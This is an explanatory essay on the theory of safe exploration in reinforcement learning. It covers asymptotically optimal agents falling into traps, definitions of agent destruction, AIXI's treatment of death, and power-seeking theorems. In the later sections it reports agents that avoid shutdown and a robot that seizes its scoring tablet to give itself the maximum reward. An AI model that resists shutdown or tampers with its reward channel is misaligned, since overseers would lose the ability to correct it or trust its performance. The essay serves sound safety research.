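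$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big(V^*_k - V^\pi_k\big) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

A slot machine has two levers, one that pays out two times in three and one that pays out one time in three. The strong definition requires the agent's probability of pulling the better lever to approach 1, while the weak definition requires only that the share of its pulls on that lever approach 1. An agent that pulls the worse lever on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one otherwise, is weakly optimal. With a fixed discount factor it isn't strongly optimal, because it loses the same amount on each of those steps, however late they come.

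Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all these environments, for any computable discount function. Their proof uses an environment in which the action "up" pays ½ and "down" pays 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must at some point stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical, except that after that point a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes such a run, so its value stays at ½ or less, when it could have been at least ¾.

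This result need not hold for agents that act partly at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) points out that an agent can explore with probability $1/t$ on step $t$, so that it explores less and less often but never stops. Such an agent makes about 14 exploratory moves in its first million steps and another 7 by its billionth. The paper's agent, Inq, also has an exploration probability that goes to zero. It was the first agent proved to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided it doesn't become more and more farsighted over time.

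Under both definitions, an agent stuck in hell still counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter thought this was unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments, and *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives it as one reason researchers typically assume ergodicity.

### Why the guarantee forces an agent to try everything

An agent can enter a trap and still satisfy the guarantee, and sometimes it must enter one to satisfy it. The simplest case is the Heaven or Hell problem, where the agent chooses between a familiar action worth ½ per step and an untried one.

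If the untried action leads to heaven, an agent that never tries it stays ½ below the best attainable value forever, so an asymptotically optimal agent must try it with probability 1. If the action leads to hell, the agent's observations are the same until it tries the action, so it again does so with probability 1. It then stays in hell but still counts as asymptotically optimal.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) made this point informally in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. They warned that any trap could hold "hidden treasure", so an asymptotically optimal agent cannot leave any trap unexplored. Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved this in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, and the first version of the paper states that traps are "not only a risk, but a certainty" for such agents. Elliot Catt joined them as an author for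 the revised version.

The theorem also covers actions that the agent has already tried many times. Suppose a robot keeps passing the top of a stairwell, and each time it drives forward there, it has a 1% chance of falling in. It has driven forward 200 times without falling and has gained nothing from it. The proof shows that a strongly asymptotically optimal robot can't stop driving forward there, even though stopping would be reasonable.

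The proof needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and Hutter call *No Heaven*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the assumption is that the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to 1 in the long run:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^\pi_t < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

The argument then has four steps:

1. Imagine a lookalike environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the robot has driven forward at the stairwell 201 times. After that, it pays a reward of 1 for ever. If a program can simulate the true environment, another program can simulate this one. The lookalike therefore belongs to the class, and the guarantee has to hold there too.
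2. Suppose the robot stops for good after 200 tries, although it continues to pass the stairwell. All its observations are then the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both.
3. In the lookalike, the robot is only one action away from a reward of 1 for ever, so the best attainable value is 1 every time it passes the stairwell. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value stays below 1 by some margin.
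4. That gap returns every time the robot passes the stairwell, so it never shrinks to zero. The robot is then not strongly asymptotically optimal in the lookalike, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same argument works with any number in place of 200, so the robot can never stop for good. It also extends to plans with several steps. A robot that takes the first step of a plan infinitely often is infinitely often one action away from completing a two-step plan. The argument then applies to the second step, then the third, and so on.

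Cohen and Hutter call the result the *Try Everything Lemma*. It applies to any situation that a program can recognise and any plan that a program can carry out. If the situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the plan from that situation infinitely often, for any chosen number of consecutive steps.

The No Heaven assumption matters in the third step, because an agent that already earns almost the maximum loses almost nothing by ignoring a possible heaven. The assumption is fairly weak. It allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, and for an agent with a fixed discount factor, a reward of 0 on every thousandth step is enough to satisfy it. Cohen and Hutter say it could fail if people decided to give an agent near-maximal rewards for ever. If the agent could recognise that decision, it could stop exploring, which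 they say would basically amount to freezing its policy.

### From trying everything to certain destruction

The lemma leads to the main theorem through a definition of when an event remains possible. An *event* here is any property of the agent's entire history, such as "the robot falls down the stairwell at some point". An event is *accessible infinitely often* if four things exist:

- a situation that a program can recognise and that occurs infinitely often, such as being at the top of the stairwell
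- a plan that a program can carry out, such as driving forward
- a number of steps $k$ for which to follow the plan
- a fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$ that following the plan for $k$ steps from that situation causes the event, independently of earlier attempts.

Cohen and Hutter say that an event *becomes inaccessible* if it isn't accessible infinitely often. This means that from some time on, the agent never gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with any fixed probability, however small.

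Now suppose an event $E$ is accessible infinitely often. By the Try Everything Lemma, the agent carries out the plan infinitely often. Some of these attempts may overlap, so the revised proof counts only attempts that don't. Each one causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so

$$\Pr[E \text{ has not happened after } n \text{ attempts}] \le (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is the delivery robot's survival curve, which falls to about 37% after 100 attempts and approaches zero as the number of attempts goes to infinity. This leads to the theorem that, if the No Heaven assumption holds, then for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point where the event becomes inaccessible.

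If the event is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that either the agent is destroyed or its destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and Hutter call the second outcome *incapacitation*.

The proof doesn't use the fact that destruction is bad, so the theorem also implies that the agent will either find a hidden treasure or lose access to it. The theorem doesn't establish whether the agent will find the treasure or be destroyed first. If destruction comes first, the treasure presumably becomes inaccessible.

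Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps when there are any. Cohen and Hutter consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker guarantee than sublinear regret, yet agents that meet it are still certain to fall into traps.

Under a second theorem, which covers weakly optimal agents, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or stop being *regularly* accessible. This conclusion is weaker because "regularly" replaces "infinitely often", and means on a share of steps that doesn't fall to zero in the long run. A robot that passes a stairwell on one step in a hundred passes it regularly, but a robot that passes it only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on doesn't, even though it passes it infinitely often. A weakly optimal agent may skip a possible heaven on a vanishing share of steps,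 so it may always ignore a stairwell that it passes this rarely.

### Which agents the theorems cover

Cohen and Hutter name three existing agents that their results apply to. All three start with a probability for each possible environment and update these probabilities as they observe more. The *effective horizon* in the table is the stretch of future steps that carries all but a small share of the discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, 99% of the weight is in the next 459 steps.

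| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Draws an environment at random from its beliefs and follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon | Optimal in mean: the expected gap $V^*_t - V^\pi_t$ goes to 0 |
| BayesExp | Seeks information for a whole effective horizon whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls towards zero | Weakly optimal, if the horizon grows more slowly than $t$ |
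| Inq | Sets out on information-seeking expeditions of every length, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn | Strongly optimal, if the horizon stays bounded |

Neither theorem clearly covers Thompson sampling. Leike and colleagues show that it is not strongly optimal and leave open whether it is weakly optimal. Optimality in mean doesn't imply weak optimality, although the 2019 paper on Inq describes Thompson sampling as weakly optimal. Cohen and Hutter address this by stating that all three agents satisfy the Try Everything Lemma directly, even if the No Heaven assumption fails.

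Until the robot tries the stairwell again, the lookalike environment predicts every observation exactly as well as the true one, so the evidence can't make it less likely relative to the truth. A Thompson sampling agent therefore keeps some minimum chance of drawing the lookalike, and when it does, it follows the policy that is best there and heads for the stairwell. If nothing good happens, the agent rules out that lookalike, but the next one, in which one more try leads to heaven, is still possible, so the agent keeps exploring.

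For the revised version of their paper, Cohen and Hutter also simulated simplified forms of the three agents in a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that fell into one received a reward of −30 on every step from then on. According to the paper, the agents explored until they fell into the traps. The simulations show that this kind of exploration can lead to a trap within a run short enough to simulate. They don't test the theorem itself, because the agents considered only a limited range of grids and planned only six steps ahead.

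### How long certainty can take

The theorems do not specify when the agent will be destroyed, and it could be very far in the future. Suppose an agent tries a certain action with probability $1/t$ on step $t$, and the action destroys it 1% of the time. Destruction is certain in the long run, but the agent has an even chance of surviving for roughly $10^{30}$ steps. At a million steps per second, that is more than a million times the age of the universe, so an engineer need not worry about it. If the agent instead tries the action on 10% of all steps, destruction is also certain, but the agent has an even chance of being destroyed within about 700 steps, which is a practical concern.

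A general estimate of the time is unlikely. Leike and colleagues give no rate at which Thompson sampling approaches optimality, and they think concrete rates are probably impossible for such a broad class of environments. Instead, one has to calculate or measure how often a particular agent takes a particular risk.

### How broad the agent's uncertainty has to be

The theorems apply to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. A commenter on *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Cohen's forum post about the paper, objected that these environments include universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that people know this won't happen, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure it won't, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between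 giving up knowledge and destroying ourselves.

The objection is right about the stairwell. The proof depends on infinitely many lookalike environments in which the 201st, 202nd or 203rd attempt leads to heaven. A designer can exclude all of them by building in the assumption that the same action in the same state always has the same outcome probabilities. Two hundred fruitless attempts would then be strong evidence that another would fail too. Cohen and Hutter avoid this assumption because they want results about advanced agents in the real world, where an agent can't observe the full state and may never be in exactly the same state twice.

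But the objection fails for actions that the agent has never tried. The Heaven or Hell problem satisfies the assumption of constant probabilities, and its class contains only two environments. An agent with a guarantee for both still has to take the untried action. To avoid that, the designer has to exclude the heaven environment from the class or accept that the agent may miss heaven. Excluding it requires prior knowledge of the particular danger, namely that the untried action leads to nothing worth having.

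### Idealised agents and agents that stop exploring

No deterministic program can implement an agent with the full guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter show this with an environment that contains a copy of the agent's program and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the copy's. The agent always gets 0, although it could always have gotten 1. Their proof leaves open whether a program that uses random numbers could be weakly optimal. Inq uses random numbers, but its initial beliefs depend on the length of the shortest program that produces each environment, which no program can calculate in general. Any version of Inq that can be run is an approximation with a smaller class of environments.

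The theorems are therefore more useful for choosing a goal than for predicting what any particular system will do. They show that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal for an agent in an environment with irreversible dangers, because the closer the agent gets to it, the more thoroughly it has to test those dangers.

Cohen draws a more sweeping conclusion in the forum post: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." Cohen would rather have a person or another trusted entity explore on the agent's behalf. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, mostly agreed but defended a more limited kind of exploration. Shah often tries new foods without knowing whether they will taste good, but is quite confident that they aren't poisonous. An agent could similarly explore when it is uncertain about the reward but confident, based on its model of the world, that no permanent harm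 will follow.

This is consistent with the theorem, because an agent that explores like this gives up asymptotic optimality. It will never find a heaven that it can reach only by doing something its model classifies as dangerous. It does contradict the advice never to explore, and I think Shah is right on that point. But the agent's safety then depends on its model being right about what is poisonous.

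The theorems also don't apply to agents that stop exploring altogether. AIXI, an idealised agent that always maximises expected reward according to its beliefs, isn't asymptotically optimal and may eventually decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and Hutter call this reasonable behaviour given their result.

An agent that no longer explores can still face the delivery robot's problem. If designers freeze the robot's policy while it prefers the direct route, the robot will still have only a 37% chance of completing its next 100 trips.

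## What separates being destroyed from being incapacitated?

The theorem about asymptotically optimal agents allows two outcomes, destruction and incapacitation. Destruction is an event in which the agent stops functioning as an agent. Incapacitation is a permanent condition in which the agent has no recurring opportunity to be destroyed. A robot that smashes at the foot of a stairwell is destroyed. If its motors burn out on level ground instead, it is incapacitated, because it can't reach the stairwell or anything else that would destroy it.

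The word "incapacitation" implies that the second outcome is also a loss. In the revised version of their paper, Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that an advanced agent in the real world has ordinary abilities that it could use to destroy itself, so if it can't destroy itself, it must have lost some of them. For example, a machine that can drive a lorry can also drive it into a wall. They make an exception for a chess program, which has lost nothing because its only actions are moves on a board and it never had a way to destroy itself.

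### What counts as destruction

Cohen and Hutter's theorem holds for any definition of destruction, so they don't settle on one. They suggest two simple definitions: all the agent's future rewards are 0, or its future observations and rewards no longer depend on its actions. Some fairly ordinary cases meet one definition but not the other.

| Situation | Rewards are 0 for ever | Actions have no effect |
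|---|---|---|
| The robot burns, and its sensors and motors with it | destroyed | destroyed |
| The robot works, but never earns a reward again | destroyed | not destroyed |
| The robot can't move, but its camera works and it gets a reward of 1 per step | not destroyed | destroyed |

A third definition, for readers who dislike the first two, relies on a human judge. In principle, the wiring of a person's brain determines how likely that person is to give each possible answer to a question on a computer screen. The person would see the agent's whole history and be asked, "Does it seem like this agent was destroyed?" If the probability of a yes exceeds 0.9 at any point, the history counts as one in which the agent was destroyed. Nobody could write this definition out, but it is fully formal, and the theorem requires only that such a definition exists. However, the judge sees only the agent's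 actions, observations and rewards, so a robot's faulty camera could mislead the judge about the robot's condition.

Kosoy counts any event that violates the boundary between agent and environment as destroying the agent. The standard model assumes that the environment affects the agent only through the agent's observations and rewards. Under this definition, if a hacker rewrites a robot's program, the original agent no longer exists, even though the robot still moves, sees and earns rewards.

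Software agents can be copied, which makes it harder to say when one has been destroyed. If the same program controls two robots and one of them burns, that robot's history has ended by any of these definitions, while the other's continues. Whether the agent survives depends on whether "the agent" means the program or one particular run of it. Restoring a backup raises the same question. If an engineer restores last night's copy, the program gets something like a reset, but any damage the robot did today remains.

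### Safe, but formally incapacitated

An event can become inaccessible for any reason, including that the agent is now safe. Suppose a robot drives into a padded hall with a charging point, where nothing it does can damage it, and the door locks behind it. The robot can no longer destroy itself, so it satisfies the formal condition for incapacitation, even though its wheels, arm and camera all work and it earns as much reward as before.

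The lock matters because if the robot could open the door, it could leave the hall at any time, drive to the stairwell and keep going, so its destruction would still be accessible. Moving somewhere safe therefore satisfies the condition only if the agent can't go back or the danger has gone.

An agent can satisfy the condition and still be in danger. Suppose the robot can drive off the top step at any time, but its owner adds padding after each fall, so that the $k$-th fall destroys it with probability $1/(k+1)^2$. The definition of accessibility requires every attempt to succeed with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$, but here the probability shrinks toward zero. Destruction therefore counts as inaccessible, even though a robot that keeps driving off the step has a 50% chance of eventually being destroyed.

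Getting from "inaccessible" to "incapacitated" requires the extra premise that an agent that keeps its ordinary abilities also keeps some recurring, recognisable way to destroy itself with at least a fixed probability. An agent without such a way must then have lost abilities. The premise is plausible for an agent that uses tools in the open world, but false for the chess program and the robot in the hall. In his summary of the paper, Rohin Shah goes further and treats incapacitation as so unlikely that one should expect destruction. That may be a sensible judgement about the world, but it isn't part of the proof.

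The premise could also fail for very capable agents. A program that has sent copies of itself to thousands of machines it doesn't control may be unable to delete them all. If destruction means the end of every copy, such a program can't destroy itself, yet few people would call it incapacitated.

### What the end is worth to the agent

How an agent behaves towards its own destruction depends on the value it gives that outcome, which a definition of destruction doesn't specify. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a model can include such a value without anyone having chosen it.

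They studied the idealised agent AIXI and used the word *percept* for an observation together with its reward. For technical reasons, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. The shortfall after history $h$ and action $a$ is

$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a),$$

where $\nu(e \mid h,a)$ is the probability of percept $e$. Martin and colleagues interpret $L$ as the probability that the agent dies at that step. No percept arrives, and since the agent is only a rule for choosing an action after each percept, it never acts again.

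Death can be modelled as a shortfall in the probabilities an agent assigns to its next percept, which then sum to less than 1, or as an absorbing state that returns the same percept forever. Every policy provably has the same value in both models if the absorbing state has a reward of 0. An agent whose probabilities sum to less than 1 therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, even though its design doesn't specify that value.

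Normally, adding the same constant to every reward makes no difference to what an agent prefers. Here it does, because the value of death stays at 0 while the other rewards move. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a small environment in which the effect is easy to calculate. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a probability of ½ that the interaction ends and the agent gets nothing. Step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$, so always acting safely is worth 1 in total. Always taking the risk is worth

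$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} \times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The table shows what happens if the designers subtract 3 from both rewards, making them −2 and −1.

| How the agent values the steps after the end | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per step, original rewards | 1 | 2/3 | safe |
| 0 per step, other rewards lowered by 3 | −2 | −1/3 | risky |
| −3 per step, other rewards also lowered by 3 | −2 | −7/3 | safe |
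| Unknown, so the lowest possible reward of 1, original rewards | 1 | 4/3 | risky |

In the second row, the agent prefers the risky action partly because it may end the negative rewards. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an agent that knows its environment. If all rewards are non-negative and some alternative has a positive value, the agent avoids certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death whenever an action would bring it about.

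They suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to, instead of improving itself until it was a threat. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe means of self-destruction would be difficult. The tripwire also depends on the agent valuing death at 0. As the third row shows, an agent that lowers the value of its death along with everything else goes back to acting safely.

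Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the shortfall has much to do with death, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. AIXI combines the predictions of all programs of a certain kind, and no algorithm can filter out those that eventually stop producing output. A program that does so has failed to predict the next percept, which is different from predicting that there won't be one.

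Their alternative is to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of assigning that probability to possible continuations and uses the lowest resulting expected value. In the last row of the table, the lowest reward the environment can give is 1, so the agent prefers the risky action despite its pessimism. If the lowest possible reward were 0, the two interpretations would give the same values. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

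Even if the shortfall does represent death, a surviving agent will come to underestimate the risk. Suppose it initially gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that each step is safe and that each step carries a 1% risk of death. Under the risky hypothesis, the chance of surviving 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, so an agent that survives them lowers the probability of that hypothesis to 27%. After 500 steps it is below 1%. If the risky hypothesis is true, the next step still carries a 1% risk. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated probability of death goes to 0 in this way whatever the true risk, because the agent never observes its own death, which is the only observation that could correct the estimate.

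An AIXI agent becomes confident that it will survive a dangerous action only by taking that action. If it never jumps off a cliff, it can go on believing that the jump would kill it. Its confidence is therefore no evidence that it can no longer be destroyed.

### Doomed agents and spectators

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, define a terminal state as one in which an agent's sensors, policy and motors no longer function. An agent is *mortal* if its world contains such states and nobody resets it afterwards. They define terminal states from the agent's own perspective, so a robot that a technician later rebuilds from its parts was still in a terminal state.

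An agent can be doomed before it is destroyed. It loses its *integrity* when it will enter a terminal state whatever it does. A robot that has rolled off the top step but hasn't yet landed still functions, so it isn't destroyed. It isn't incapacitated in any useful sense either, since it is about to be destroyed. Such a state is a *dead-end*, from which every continuation ends in failure, though perhaps much later.

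One measure of an agent's ability is *empowerment*, its capacity to influence the variety of future states. If each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. A robot that can reach eight states has an empowerment of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. In a terminal state, every action leads to the same state, so empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$.

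Empowerment is a better test for incapacitation than the inability to destroy oneself, because it measures the loss of ability directly. It correctly classifies the robot in the padded hall as capable and the motionless robot with a working camera as incapacitated. But the result depends on the number of steps considered. A robot in a small locked room may have as much empowerment over three steps as one that is free to leave, but far less over three hundred.

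### Shutdown as a state that leads only to itself

Many models represent shutdown the same way they represent death, as a single state that leads only to itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines how much depends on this choice. It critiques theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which suggest that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

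Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the average, over possible reward functions $R$, of how well an agent could do from there:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R$ is the highest discounted reward the agent can attain. The formula leaves out the current state's reward because power concerns the future. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward forever, so the power of shutdown is the average reward, ½. In a room with three states, where the agent can move freely or stay put, a patient agent settles in the state with the highest reward. The highest of three random rewards averages ¾, so the agent has more power in the room than in shutdown.

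The theorems also concern how often each choice is optimal. If we assign four different rewards to these four states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the arrangements. A patient agent would choose the room in the other three quarters.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, each something like counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has twelve states, it contains the highest reward in 12 of every 15 arrangements, so by the same reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues could accept this conclusion, but then engineers can prevent the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. Alternatively, they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, but then the number of states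 no longer supports any conclusion about shutdown either.

This is a good objection to the counting argument, but some agents have a reason to avoid shutdown that doesn't rely on counting. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with non-negative rewards that values shutdown at 0 will avoid guaranteed shutdown whenever it expects anything better, regardless of how many states the model includes. A particular agent's choice depends on the reward it assigns to being off. Thorstad similarly argues that an agent maximises its own values, not rearrangements of them.

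Dreamland also shows how much definitions of a bad end can differ. The agent is still running, so it isn't destroyed, but it is incapacitated in the formal sense if counting sheep can't damage it. Whether it is in a trap depends on how much reward it gets for counting sheep. Its owner might still consider this outcome a success. Ordinary shutdown is similar, since the owner can usually restart the machine, and the state is absorbing only because the agent can't restart itself.

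### Whose catastrophe is it?

A trap lowers the reward that the agent can still get, but harming other people may not. Suppose a delivery robot earns 90 points per trip through a crowd and 80 by a longer route, and each trip through the crowd has a 1% chance of injuring a pedestrian but leaves the robot unharmed. If injuries don't affect its reward, the route through the crowd earns more on every trip and contains no trap, so even perfect protection against traps would not change the robot's behaviour. Over 100 trips through the crowd, it has a 63% chance of injuring at least one person.

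Kosoy nevertheless considers traps central to the risk from AI, and models attacks on the user, corruption of the reward channel and harmful self-modification as traps. This works only if the reward that the agent maximises reflects the loss. Suppose a user scores a household robot's work on a tablet, and the robot takes the tablet and enters the top score for ever. The robot then receives the highest possible reward, even though it has done permanent damage by the standard of what the user wanted. Self-modification has the same ambiguity, because a robot that rewrites its goals may do very well by the new ones.

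Kosoy addresses corrupted rewards by changing the agent's hypotheses about its environment. Each hypothesis specifies which states are corrupt, and the designers replace those states with an inescapable state that has a reward of 0. Taking the tablet then leads into an ordinary trap, and the agent can use the same methods against it as against any other.

Shah objected that the main difficulty is having the right hypotheses. Kosoy replied that this requirement adds little, because an agent capable enough to be dangerous needs sophisticated models of the world anyway, including models of people. But a model can predict people well without identifying which scores are corrupt. A false top score looks exactly like a real one, so the agent needs that information from its designers or from someone it can ask.

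Shah also thought that an AI system was far more likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe on purpose than by accident. Kosoy answered that most deliberate harm of this kind can also be seen as ignorance, because an agent that hacks its reward channel doesn't know how its rewards are corrupted. This applies to an agent that is trying to maximise the intended reward and mistakes a corrupt score for it, but not to one that knows the difference and prefers the corrupt score.

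Conversely, an agent's destruction isn't always a catastrophe. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by blocking bullets with its own body. The essay considers three ways to model the robot's end:

- **A special observation** that the robot receives for ever after its death. All deaths then have the same value, so the robot can't prefer one in which the client survives.
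- **A "ghost"** that goes on observing the world but can't affect it. The robot can then value the client's survival, but Kosoy considers this too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour.
- **Many dead states** that look identical to the robot but have different rewards. "Dead, client alive" can be worth 1 per step and "dead, client dead" 0.

If there are many dead states, the robot's destruction need not be a trap, because it can lead to a higher reward than survival would. But the robot can't learn these rewards from experience, and guarantees based on regret no longer apply. Kosoy suggests that an advisor who knows the dangers might make such guarantees possible again.

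Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that an agent's vulnerability could lead it to care about others. An agent that must preserve its options over a long period may depend on other agents, which would give it a reason to protect their ability to act. They present this as a framework for future research and acknowledge that agents may also gain options in the short term by restricting others. An agent may not depend on a pedestrian on its delivery route, however, and would then lack this reason to protect that person.

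The theorem about asymptotically optimal agents also applies to harm done to others. If the event is "the robot injures a pedestrian", then under the same assumptions the robot will, with probability 1, either injure one or lose every recurring opportunity to do so. Penalizing the robot for injuries doesn't change this, because it still has to test whether the next collision leads to heaven. An engineer would want the second outcome, in which the event becomes inaccessible. The padded hall would achieve this, as would destroying the robot before it injured a pedestrian.

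## Does careful planning under uncertainty keep an agent out of traps?

Before an agent tries something dangerous, it can work out what it would learn, how it would use that knowledge and what it could lose. An agent that does this perfectly is *Bayes-optimal*. Unlike an asymptotically optimal agent, it doesn't have to try everything. But whether it stays out of traps depends on the beliefs it starts with, and the calculation is often too hard to carry out.

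### Planning through one's own learning

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each environment it might be in. After every observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over the prior. Reward earned during learning counts too, so the agent must "plan through its own learning", in the words of *BAMDP Shaping* (2024).

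The usual way to set up this problem is to make the agent's belief $b$ part of the state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the resulting equation for the best attainable value:

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V^*(s',b') \Big).$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,b,a)$ is the average of all the environments' predictions, weighted by the current belief $b$, and $b'$ is the belief after the agent sees $s'$. The equation has no separate term for curiosity or caution. Information is valuable because it helps the agent choose better later, and a trap is bad because the value stays low whatever the agent learns there.

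Suppose a robot earns ½ per step in its room. A door that locks behind it leads to heaven (a reward of 1 per step) with probability 30%, and otherwise to hell (0 per step). If we scale values so that a reward of 1 on every step counts as 1, staying is worth 0.5 and going through the door is worth 0.3. Now suppose there is a window that shows what is behind the door, but the robot spends ten steps without reward to look through it. With a discount factor of 0.99, looking first and then deciding is worth

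$$0.99^{10}\,(0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5) \approx 0.59,$$

so the robot looks first. It would accept a detour of up to 26 steps, or up to 262 with a discount factor of 0.999.

A Thompson sampling agent never looks through the window, because it acts as if one randomly drawn environment were the true one and so has no reason to check. In 30% of draws, the drawn environment has heaven behind the door, and the agent goes through. Staying in the room teaches it nothing, so the odds are the same at each draw, and after ten draws it has about a 3% chance of still being in the room. When it goes through the door, it has a 70% chance of ending up in hell.

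### AIXI, and an agent that stops exploring

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent with the broadest prior. It considers every environment that a program can simulate, including random ones, and gives environment $\nu$ a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Simpler environments therefore start out more probable. No program can compute what AIXI does. Leike proves that even a program that keeps revising its answers forever cannot converge on AIXI's policy, although it can converge on one whose value is within any chosen margin of AIXI's. AIXI is therefore useful mainly for studying what ideal planning would achieve with unlimited computing power.

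Cohen and colleagues use a much smaller prior to show how such an agent can explore at first and later stop. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step $i$, and 1 from step $i$ onwards. The agent assigns probability ½ to action 1 always giving 0, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ Its discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent never tries action 1, its value is 0.5. If it tries action 1 at step 0, there is a probability of ¼ that the action pays at once, and the agent can then collect 1 per step forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and goes back to action 0. The value of this plan is

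$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

so a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early on.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 ever pays falls to 1/103. Even if it were certain to pay on the next attempt in all the remaining cases, another attempt would be worth at most

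$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. Action 0 reveals nothing about action 1, so this comparison never changes and the agent never tries again. By the same arithmetic, a failure at step 8 or any later step is enough to end exploration for good.

This example has no trap, since a failed attempt loses only half a point. Suppose instead that taking action 1 too early sends the agent to hell forever. An attempt at step $n$ then succeeds with probability $\frac{n+1}{2(n+2)}$, which is always below ½. An attempt is therefore always worth less than the safe 0.5, so the agent never takes action 1. It stays out of hell but also gives up on heaven, which had a 50% chance of eventually opening.

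But a small change in the agent's beliefs can remove this caution. If the probability that action 1 never pays is 40% instead of 50%, and the other probabilities rise in proportion, the best plan is to wait until step 9 and then take action 1, with a 45% chance of ending up in hell. This plan has an expected value of about 0.518, compared with 0.5 for staying safe. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore accepts an almost even chance of permanent ruin for an expected gain of less than 0.02.

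### A prior that no experience can correct

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI's behavior can depend heavily on its prior. For any computable policy, however poor, they construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it as long as AIXI expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. This prior assigns high probability to AIXI going to "hell", where reward is zero forever, if it deviates from the policy. They call it the *dogmatic prior* because the threat of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

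The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, the weighted average of all the environments AIXI considers. Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent is to follow.

1. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
2. Choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and form the new mixture $\xi' = \frac{1}{2}\nu + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. This still gives some weight to every environment, so it is a legitimate universal prior.
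3. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations with the same probabilities. No evidence can favour one over the other, so the agent's relative belief in $\nu$ remains $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$.
4. Deviating from $\pi$ is therefore worth at most $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$, because $\nu$ then pays nothing and $\xi$ pays at most 1. If the agent expects more than $\varepsilon$ from following $\pi$, it follows $\pi$.

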